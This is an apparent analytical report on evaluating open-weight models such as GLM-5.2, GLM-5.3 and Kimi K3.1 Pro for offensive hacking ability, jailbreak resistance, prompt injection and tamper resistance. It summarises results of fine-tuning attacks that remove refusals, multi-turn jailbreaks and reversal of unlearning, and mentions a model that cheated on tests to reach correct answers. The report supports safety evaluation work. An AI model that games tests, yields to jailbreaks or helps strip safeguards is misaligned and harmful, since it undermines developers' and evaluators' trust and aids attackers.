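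A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral observer, but the precedent is still useful. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the companies' most capable hacking models.

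Z.ai says in the model card that GLM-5.3's hacking ability developed faster than it expected. But Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. Both can be true, since the size of the improvement may have surprised the company. Even so, a developer that trains a model to find security flaws can reasonably be expected to arrange outside testing before training ends.

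It's unclear how much the partners' review revealed about the model that people can now download. The model card contains benchmark scores but no findings from the partners. Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the refusals are in the weights, so if the partners tested GLM-5.3 with all these protections in place, they tested a safer system than the one Z.ai published. They also learned little about what fine-tuning could do to the model if they could only prompt it.

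Both intervals were also short, at 11 days for Moonshot and 14 for Z.ai, while CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 only after 22 days. A staged release would give outsiders a better chance to find serious problems if they received the weights, had time to fine-tune them, and could report before the developer fixed a release date. Tse and colleagues include controlled downloads for approved users among the options for riskier models. Sharing weights early risks a leak. For a developer that plans to publish them anyway, a leak would do the most damage if the tests showed that publication would be a mistake.

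### Who the testers are and what they want

After release, every group in the table can get the weights. Before release, they depend much more on the developer.

| Tester | Access before release | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full, including training data | Low, because it usually wants to release the model | Plenty of hardware, but it may lack biologists or classified material |
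| Government institutes | By invitation, or through a public interface | Independent of the developer, but not of politics | Specialists and private tests, within limited budgets |
| Non-profits | Mostly by invitation | Depends on their funding and ties to developers | Often strong expertise, usually little hardware |
| Academics | Mostly by invitation | Usually high, unless a company supplies money or equipment | Wide expertise, but usually too little hardware for the largest models |
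| Security firms | Sometimes, as selected partners | Mixed, because they sell protection and may want to be invited again | Strong on hacking, weaker on biology |

Academics do much of the published work. Nearly 90% of the open-model papers in the CSET sample had authors at academic institutions, and about half had authors at companies; many had both. Miller and colleagues point out that academics are more likely to publish their work, so these shares may understate how much testing companies do in private.

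Security firms can find problems that general tests miss. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers politically sensitive, according to Just Security. Rival developers also have the hardware and expertise to test open-weight models, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. People may suspect their motives, but other well-equipped testers can check their claims on the same weights.

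Large cloud companies have the hardware to test open-weight models and a commercial relationship with the people who use them, yet they have done little testing in public. A Just Security article identified only one major provider, Microsoft, that had publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now states that models the company doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves customers to assess the risk.

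Government institutes come closest to combining independence with the necessary expertise, but their results may not reach the public promptly. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. A former official who was then leading AI diplomacy at the State Department writes that the findings were delayed for months because the Commerce Department's leadership was indecisive. This is one participant's account. The delay did not affect the release, since the weights were already public, but companies deciding whether to use the model during those months did so without the government's evidence.

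Chinese developers also have reason to be wary of CAISI because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which could use its powers to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. A Just Security article proposes basing such restrictions on test results. A Chinese developer that gave CAISI early access could therefore be helping the government build a case against its own product.

Developers also have commercial reasons to limit outsiders' access. Miller and colleagues say that providers of closed models do so partly to protect their intellectual property, competitiveness and revenue. Intellectual property is a weaker reason when the developer is about to publish the weights, although its training data and methods may still be secret. Delaying a release puts any developer at a disadvantage if its rivals are about to release something similar.

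However, outside testers can bring expertise and private test material that the developer lacks, and can find serious flaws while the developer can still fix them. Z.ai had a further reason to involve security companies, because it promotes GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders and says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Early access gave its partners a chance to use the model before attackers could download it. Outside testing can also reassure customers and regulators. But a developer can provide some of that reassurance even if it chooses friendly testers, limits their access and keeps their findings private, so customers and regulators should ask what the testers could do and whether they were free to publish.

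## Tests of models as released

Outsiders usually start by testing an open-weight model as its developer published it. They give it technical tasks, simulated attacks and harmful requests, and compare the results with those of other models. These tests are fairly quick because they require no fine-tuning, and they measure the success rate of the unmodified system, $h(s_0)$ in the earlier formula.

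### How the tests work

The benchmark ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and tries to write the most powerful exploit (code that turns the flaw into an attack) it can. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) scores the model by the share of milestones it reaches across all the tasks. The 16 kinds of milestone range from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses, so a model can get a respectable score without completing an exploit.

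Testers use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to see whether a model can carry out a whole attack without help. In refusal tests, they send harmful requests and count how often the model complies. CAISI has a private set of 30 hacking requests, all with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sends them with and without jailbreaks, and other AI models grade the answers.

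CAISI tried to test the same GLM-5.2 that other people would use. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, since a hosting company's settings and filters could have changed the results. It chose a version that stores most weights in 8 bits, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. To check for errors, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

CAISI then combines the benchmarks into one number for each model, using a method that educational researchers developed for exams. The method gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the chance of success is

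$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results, then sets the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time.

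This allows comparisons between models that took partly different tests, but it treats hacking as a single ability. A model that is excellent at finding flaws but poor at long attacks gets a middling score, which describes neither skill well.

### Kimi K3 and "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines divided into four subnets. Experts laid out a 32-step attack on the network. The model starts with a foothold inside it and has to complete the steps in order. Each attempt ends after 100 million tokens.

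In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at this network and also ran ExploitBench. The table includes the more exact ExploitBench figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
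| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. On ability alone, Kimi K3 was therefore better than the best open-weight model of June 2026 but clearly behind the leading closed models.

Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had turned off the filters that normally surround the American models to compare what the models could do, so the last column describes systems that ordinary customers can't use. In practice, the American models' lead in how much they help a criminal is probably smaller than their lead in the scores, and on some tasks this model might help more.

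It is also unclear from the scores why Kimi K3 did worse. The Decoder suggests that its training data may be one reason. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's model Fable. Such answers would contain little about exploits, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions. This is speculation, but if Kimi K3 mainly lacked examples, the result is less reassuring, because someone with the weights and a good collection of exploits might be able to make up part of the difference by fine-tuning.

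### What one complete run in ten means

The single complete run is worth working through, because people could easily read too much or too little into it.

One success is enough to prove that Kimi K3 can carry out an attack of this kind without a person guiding each step. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it to and gives it a foothold. The testers used the model as released, with no fine-tuning, so the danger did not come from changes they made.

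Kimi K3's true success rate is much less certain. It succeeded in one of ten independent attempts, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%. The result is still evidence that Kimi K3 performs worse on this test than the best closed model, which succeeded seven times. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance only about one time in fifty.

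If Kimi K3 had failed all ten times, that would not have shown it couldn't do the attack, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

An attacker can also try again. If the true success rate is 10%, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, each failed attempt might alert someone. "The Last Ones" has no defenders or security software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a complete route, which a real network may not have. The result therefore doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a bank.

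The nine incomplete runs are hard to interpret. Because the steps come in order, a model that gets stuck at step 17 never attempts step 18. It might be unable to do the later steps, or it might do all of them easily once a person helped it past step 17. A test of a model working alone can therefore underestimate what a moderately skilled hacker could do with it.

The institutes also did not test a fine-tuned Kimi K3. Their results suggest that in July 2026 anyone able to run the model would soon have a tool that could sometimes take over a small, badly protected network, and that the best closed models did this much more reliably.

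### GLM-5.2, as three groups tested it

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, and that it was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It solved 39.3% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

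Z.ai had published no results on hacking, but it placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI disagreed, because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private programming test. Private tests are valuable here because a model can't have seen the questions in training.

The nonprofit SaferAI reached a similar view of the model's abilities, putting GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

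SaferAI's difficulty shows why government testers ask for closed models with the filters off. Without that access, a refusal counts as a failure, and the closed model looks less able than it is. The refusals also suggest that someone with an ordinary account would have struggled to get this kind of help from Opus 4.7, while GLM-5.2 provided it freely. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that the most capable models are therefore not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

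Irregular, an AI security company, ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 on short technical tasks, multi-stage attacks, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. Its paper, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, reports that the model did best on the short tasks. It solved three that required it to combine several steps and try another approach when the first failed.

These evaluations agree well enough to rank the models roughly, but not to compare exact scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation and 24.4% in the joint assessment two weeks later, probably because the testers ran the benchmark slightly differently.

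### Why a low score offers little reassurance

A test score is best read as a lower bound on what a model can do, because an attacker could copy the tester's prompts and tools and might find better ones.

*Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), by the security team at the Chinese company Tencent, reports results on CyberGym, a benchmark with 1,507 tasks. Each task gives the model a program's source code and a short description of a flaw, and the model has to produce an input that makes the vulnerable version crash. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 solved 68.7% of the tasks with the coding tool Claude Code and 84.0% with Tencent's own system. Replacing GLM-5.1 with the newer GLM-5.2 in Tencent's system added less than one percentage point.

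In this case, the tools mattered far more than the new model. Tencent was promoting its own system, and the lower score came from Z.ai, so the two runs may have differed in other ways. Even so, a tester who used only Claude Code would have badly underestimated what GLM-5.1 could already do.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect scores. GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a short instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions. The instruction was mostly about how to lay out the answer. Testers can find such advice in a model's documentation, but no developer publishes the best prompts for hacking a company.

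Refusals can also lower a score. CAISI tested the models only with their developers' refusal training intact. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's hacking scores, since it didn't refuse the exploit tasks, but it could matter a lot for a model that refuses more. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found that removing safeguards substantially raised models' measured dangerous capabilities, and that the increase was greater for larger models.

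Test scores are not a fully reliable lower bound on a model's abilities, though, because some errors raise them. A model may have seen the test questions in training, or it may succeed by luck, especially over ten attempts. It may also cheat by finding the answer in a way the tester didn't intend. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this problem in Irregular's tests of GLM-5.2's successor. A simulated network without defenders may also be easier to attack than any real network.

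Testers can correct for most of what inflates a score by reading the records of successful runs and keeping some tests private. They have no comparable way to find out how much higher a model would have scored with a better set-up. A high score that holds up after these checks is therefore good evidence that a model is dangerous, while a low score is weak evidence that it is safe. A low score is stronger evidence if several skilled teams have tried hard to raise it. None of the groups that tested GLM-5.2 in the first weeks after its release had much time to do this.

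### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Newer releases have already overtaken both models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, also ran their own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability.

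*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. On 100 tasks that involved other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

Neither difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is large enough to rule out chance. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is more interesting because only the later training changed. Four successes in 100 is weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, but an occasional success may be enough if the attack is severe.

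Anthropic's and CAISI's ExploitBench figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Mythos Preview completed an exploit in about 14% of Anthropic's attempts but scored 57.2% in CAISI's assessment, which counted milestones. A model can reach many of these milestones without completing an exploit. Comparing Anthropic's figure for GLM-5.3 with CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 would therefore wrongly suggest that the newer model was worse.

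One Anthropic researcher also let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. This is a more realistic test than a benchmark, but a single session doesn't show how often such sessions fail.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so results from other sources are useful. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, although GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. This measure counts a scenario the model completes on one try in ten the same as one it completes every time.

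Epoch AI, a research group, chose a task that is closer to real attacks. When developers fix a security flaw in an open-source program, the fix often becomes public before users receive the update. Anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix has a short time to attack people who are still running the old version. In an October 2026 study, summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

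This is stronger evidence of possible harm than a score on a simulated network, because the software and the delay that the attack depends on were both real. It is also narrower. The published fix pointed the model to the flaw, so the study doesn't show that GLM-5.3 could find unknown flaws in Firefox at that price. An attacker with a working exploit would also still have to get people to visit a malicious page. Software makers can respond by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

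Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promotes the model for coding, 3D modelling and financial research. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the older ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June. It was the first open-weight model UK AISI had seen reach this level.

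One of these networks, "Doing Life", partly addresses the complaint that "The Last Ones" was too easy. It represents a small company that has followed basic security advice, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods switched off (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10 (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model finished the hardest network, "Zero Energy".

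Each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. UK AISI ran it as released, through an API, but switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5. As with Kimi K3, the test therefore compares the two models' abilities. An ordinary Anthropic customer would have found it harder to get the same results from Mythos 5 with the safeguards on.

With only ten attempts each, three successes against two can't show which model is better, and a real difference could easily go undetected. The description "comparable" is based on the results from all three networks together. The result does show that basic security measures, of a kind many small companies still lack, don't reliably stop a model that anyone can download.

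A reassuring result can quickly become outdated. In July, UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 well behind the leading closed models. That was correct, but by November the same developer had published a much stronger model. The two sets of tests used different networks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the improvement.

### What refusal rates show

Testers get very different refusal rates from the same model, depending on how they word the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, although each could run to 300 turns. SaferAI also saw no refusals on its tasks.

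The results are consistent with each other if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a user states bad intentions. Writing an exploit for a known flaw is a normal part of a security professional's job, and ExploitBench tasks include no stated criminal purpose. An attacker who leaves out the reason for a request may therefore get help, and CAISI reaches a similar conclusion.

Test results varied even more for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would seem very cautious if judged only by its responses to direct requests. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. After a simple bypass that required no retraining, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. In UK AISI's tests on simulated networks, it refused nothing even without a bypass.

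In similar tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their normal safeguards. But The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in other closed models, from xAI and Google, and that each jailbreak worked on many kinds of request.

Longer conversations also weaken refusals. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts designed to get past its safeguards. They also held 499 conversations, typically of five to ten turns, in which another AI model adapted its approach to the answers it received.

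| Model | Success rate of single prompts | Success rate of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Google Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

On average, 13% of single prompts and 64% of conversations succeeded. Testing only single prompts would have missed most of the problem and ranked the models differently, since Gemma did worse than average on single prompts but best in conversations.

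Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety. That may be right, but this version of Gemma has only about one billion weights, and a model that small may lose track of a long conversation or give answers too poor to count as harmful. The study didn't separate these explanations. It also tested no closed models, so it can't show that open-weight models are worse in this respect.

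Another reason for caution is that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, both played the attacker and judged whether each attack had worked. Chang and colleagues warn that some of its judgments may be wrong. A further reason is that Cisco sells the kind of products the study recommends for guarding against such attacks. The large difference between single prompts and conversations would probably remain with a better judge, but the exact percentages and small differences in rank might change.

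A high compliance rate does not necessarily mean that a model gives useful help. In CAISI's biology tests, GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a jailbreak can raise the compliance rate while giving an attacker less help.

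Refusal rates are almost irrelevant for someone who can change the weights. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, "regardless of their robustness". It describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it had tried only prompts.

The rates are much more useful for predicting what happens to everyone else. Ordinary users may be curious, angry or in distress, and a refusal can stop them or make them reconsider. A company that uses the model in a customer-service chatbot also needs to know how it behaves by default, especially if the company doesn't add filters. For that company, Cisco's conversations are a more realistic test than single prompts, because customers can send several messages.

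People who defend computer systems also need help with exploits, so more refusals aren't always better. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models breached its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that tools which stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has far more technical staff than most hospitals. Tests that count only refusals of harmful requests won't show whether a model also refuses defenders, so they should include requests for legitimate security work.

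Some safeguards protect the person running the model from other people. For example, an assistant that reads a company's email might follow instructions hidden in a message instead of its user's. CAISI tested this with emails, calendar entries and documents in a simulated office. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to design attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. These results are still meaningful after an open release, because an attacker can email the company but can't change its copy of the weights.

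## Experiments on whether safeguards survive modification

An open-weight model's refusals can stop an attacker only if removing them takes more effort than the attacker is willing to put in. Researchers estimate that effort by trying to remove the refusals. Most of these experiments use models far smaller than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, because a thorough test requires training each model many times.

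### Measuring a model before and after

Evaluators first send the original model harmful requests and score its compliance. They also measure its general ability with an ordinary exam. Then they modify the model, for example by fine-tuning it, and repeat both tests. If compliance has risen sharply and ability has barely changed, the safeguard has failed.

A general exam is necessary because tampering can ruin a model's abilities. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked for the changes that made Alibaba's Qwen3-8B most compliant, regardless of other effects. Its score on one such exam, MMLU-Pro, fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to explain how to make a weapon, but the explanation would probably be useless. The exam also helps identify bad defences, since a safeguard that leaves a model unable to answer anything will still score well on tests of harmful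 requests.

Deciding how much loss of ability to allow requires judgement, because someone who wants abusive messages can make do with a much worse model than someone who wants help with virology.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench so researchers could compare models and defences under the same attacks. They tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences against tampering.

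The benchmark has nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one changes its internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. For each model, a program tried 40 settings of each kind of tampering, or 360 attempts in total. The team then kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its starting value, so a model that started at 50% could fall no lower than 45%.

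StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored each answer's harm from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. After the worst kind of tampering, all 21 models scored above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90.

The worst kind of fine-tuning for 14 of the 21 models was a version of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a jailbreak. But almost any of the six harmful kinds would work for an attacker, since their average scores across all the models were between 0.76 and 0.84.

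Each of these scores is the best of 40 tries, so an attacker who tried once would usually do worse. StrongREJECT also gives higher scores to answers that sound convincing, without checking whether the instructions would work. A second automatic grader gave undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average of 0.76 after malicious tampering, instead of 0.85. The scores are good evidence that refusals disappear, but much weaker evidence of how useful the resulting answers are.

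Ordinary training after the base stage had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. The finished Qwen models were slightly more resistant than their base versions, while the finished Llama models were slightly less resistant, apparently because they gave better answers to harmful requests once they stopped refusing.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the version with 8 billion weights, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller Llama model. The team tried jailbreak-tuning on only one of the larger models, Qwen3-32B, which scored almost the same as the smaller Qwen. These results don't suggest that refusals become harder to remove as models grow. But Kimi K3 is far larger than either model, so applying the results to it is still a long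 extrapolation.

The added defences did little. The best of the five, TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. It lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Part of that drop occurred because the model often wrote out an answer when the exam required a letter. A more lenient grader gave it 0.24, but few developers would accept even that smaller loss in a product.

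The team then applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' exam scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and malicious tampering still produced average harm scores of at least 0.70. With most of the others, harm scores were about the same as with no defence.

Some defences worked against a deliberately weakened attack that used little training and mostly harmless data. After the team tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, Qwen3-8B's harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. A version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full attack, all of these defended models scored at least 0.82. Such defences might help a company whose training data contains a few harmful examples that nobody noticed, but they would not help against an attacker, who can train for longer on more harmful data.

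### Safeguards lost by accident

Many people weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. In TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. The harmless fine-tuning caused little loss of general ability.

The figure of 0.35 probably overstates the damage in a typical accident. It comes from the most harmful of 40 settings, whereas a hospital would choose its settings by how well the model wrote medical notes. But the hospital might not notice the damage, because the notes would still be good. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a well-meaning developer may then publish the model or offer it through an API, which would let people with worse intentions use it.

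Harmless fine-tuning can also undo defences designed to survive malicious fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's internal representation of harmful requests into random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues largely restored the model's compliance with harmful questions by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples.

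They found the same problem with TAR. One version of it is meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of biological weapons through further training, a process called unlearning. Fine-tuning on text without the hazardous material brought most of that knowledge back. Since the new text could not have taught it, the model must still have had it. This gives testers a simple way to check whether a safeguard has removed knowledge or only hidden it.

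### How a weak defence can pass its tests

Qi and colleagues retested the RepNoise and TAR models that the developers had published, mostly with the same kinds of attack as in the original papers, and found several reasons why the strong results in those papers were too optimistic.

Whether an attack succeeds can depend partly on chance. The original RepNoise evaluation used the attacker's training examples in the same order every time, so the attack always ended the same way. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings they tried, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

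They also repeated three of the attacks from the TAR paper. TAR's developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 45%, where guessing would give 25%. Over five runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the score of the original model without TAR. The developers had not misreported their results, which were within the range of the new ones, but they had stopped testing too early, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one copy of the model on which the attack works.

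The question format also affected the scores. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard test format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its written answers, it scored above 45% without any tampering. A later version fixed this, but it responded poorly to harmless biology questions as well.

Averaging results across attacks can hide the few that defeat a safeguard. TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and reported the mean. Twenty of the attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset, and only two used the cheaper, adapter-based fine-tuning that got past the defence. In an invented example, 26 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The mean is 27.5%, which makes the defence look successful, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

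Qi and colleagues compare a good claim about a defence to a safe's security rating. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover an hour-long attack with a blowtorch. A developer could likewise state which kinds of tampering, how much training and how many attempts a model's safeguards withstood.

Developers of a defence and outside testers often get widely different results. Casper and colleagues write that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best defences that other teams have tested withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A step is one update to the weights and can use dozens of examples, so the difference in units explains some of this gap, but not all of it. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers claimed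 resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, and the retests broke it with 1,000. In the published abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) claim resistance to only "hundreds of steps".

The developers of a defence have less reason than outsiders to keep attacking it after it has held. Outsiders can also study how it works before designing an attack. TAR seemed to depend partly on making the early stages of an attacker's training unstable, and Qi and colleagues designed an attack to exploit that weakness. A real attacker could study the published defence in the same way, so outsiders' results are a better guide to what would happen after a release.

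A defence that survived every kind of fine-tuning could still fail in other ways. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to train it, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

### The abilities behind the refusals

Tampering experiments can also show what a model is able to do. Prompting alone gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes modifying the model as a second test. If a very short fine-tuning run restores an ability, the model almost certainly had it already, because so little training is very unlikely to have taught it.

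In these experiments, tampering undid leading unlearning methods within 16 fine-tuning steps. The success of tampering also predicted how well jailbreaks that the testers had held back would work, and gave a cautious estimate of it. A company can therefore fine-tune its own closed model in private to estimate how bad an undiscovered jailbreak could be. That estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit, because it relies on a pattern in the attacks and models tested.

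Dombrowski and colleagues used tampering to separate what a model knows from what it is willing to say. They measured the share of dangerous biology requests that a model complied with, $c$, and its accuracy on a set of harmless questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, $a$. The questions come from a public test called WMDP. To keep refusals from affecting $a$, the team looked at which of the four options the model considered most likely, even if it would have declined to answer. They then multiplied the two:

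$$D = c \times a$$

The safety gap is the value of $D$ after someone removes the safeguards minus its value before.

In the Llama 3 family, most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. After tampering, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion, and tampering hardly changed it. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both of these models, $D$ would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 in the small one and from 0.04 to 0.81 in the large one.

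In a test of the original models, the two would have appeared about equally dangerous, because the larger model's refusals hide its much greater knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5, although two model families are too few to establish a general rule.

$D$ is a rough measure. A model that refused nothing and guessed at every knowledge question would still score about 0.25. The dangerous requests also differ from the knowledge questions, and a model that can pass a multiple-choice test on virology may still give poor advice about a real experiment. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that $D$ could overestimate the danger for this reason.

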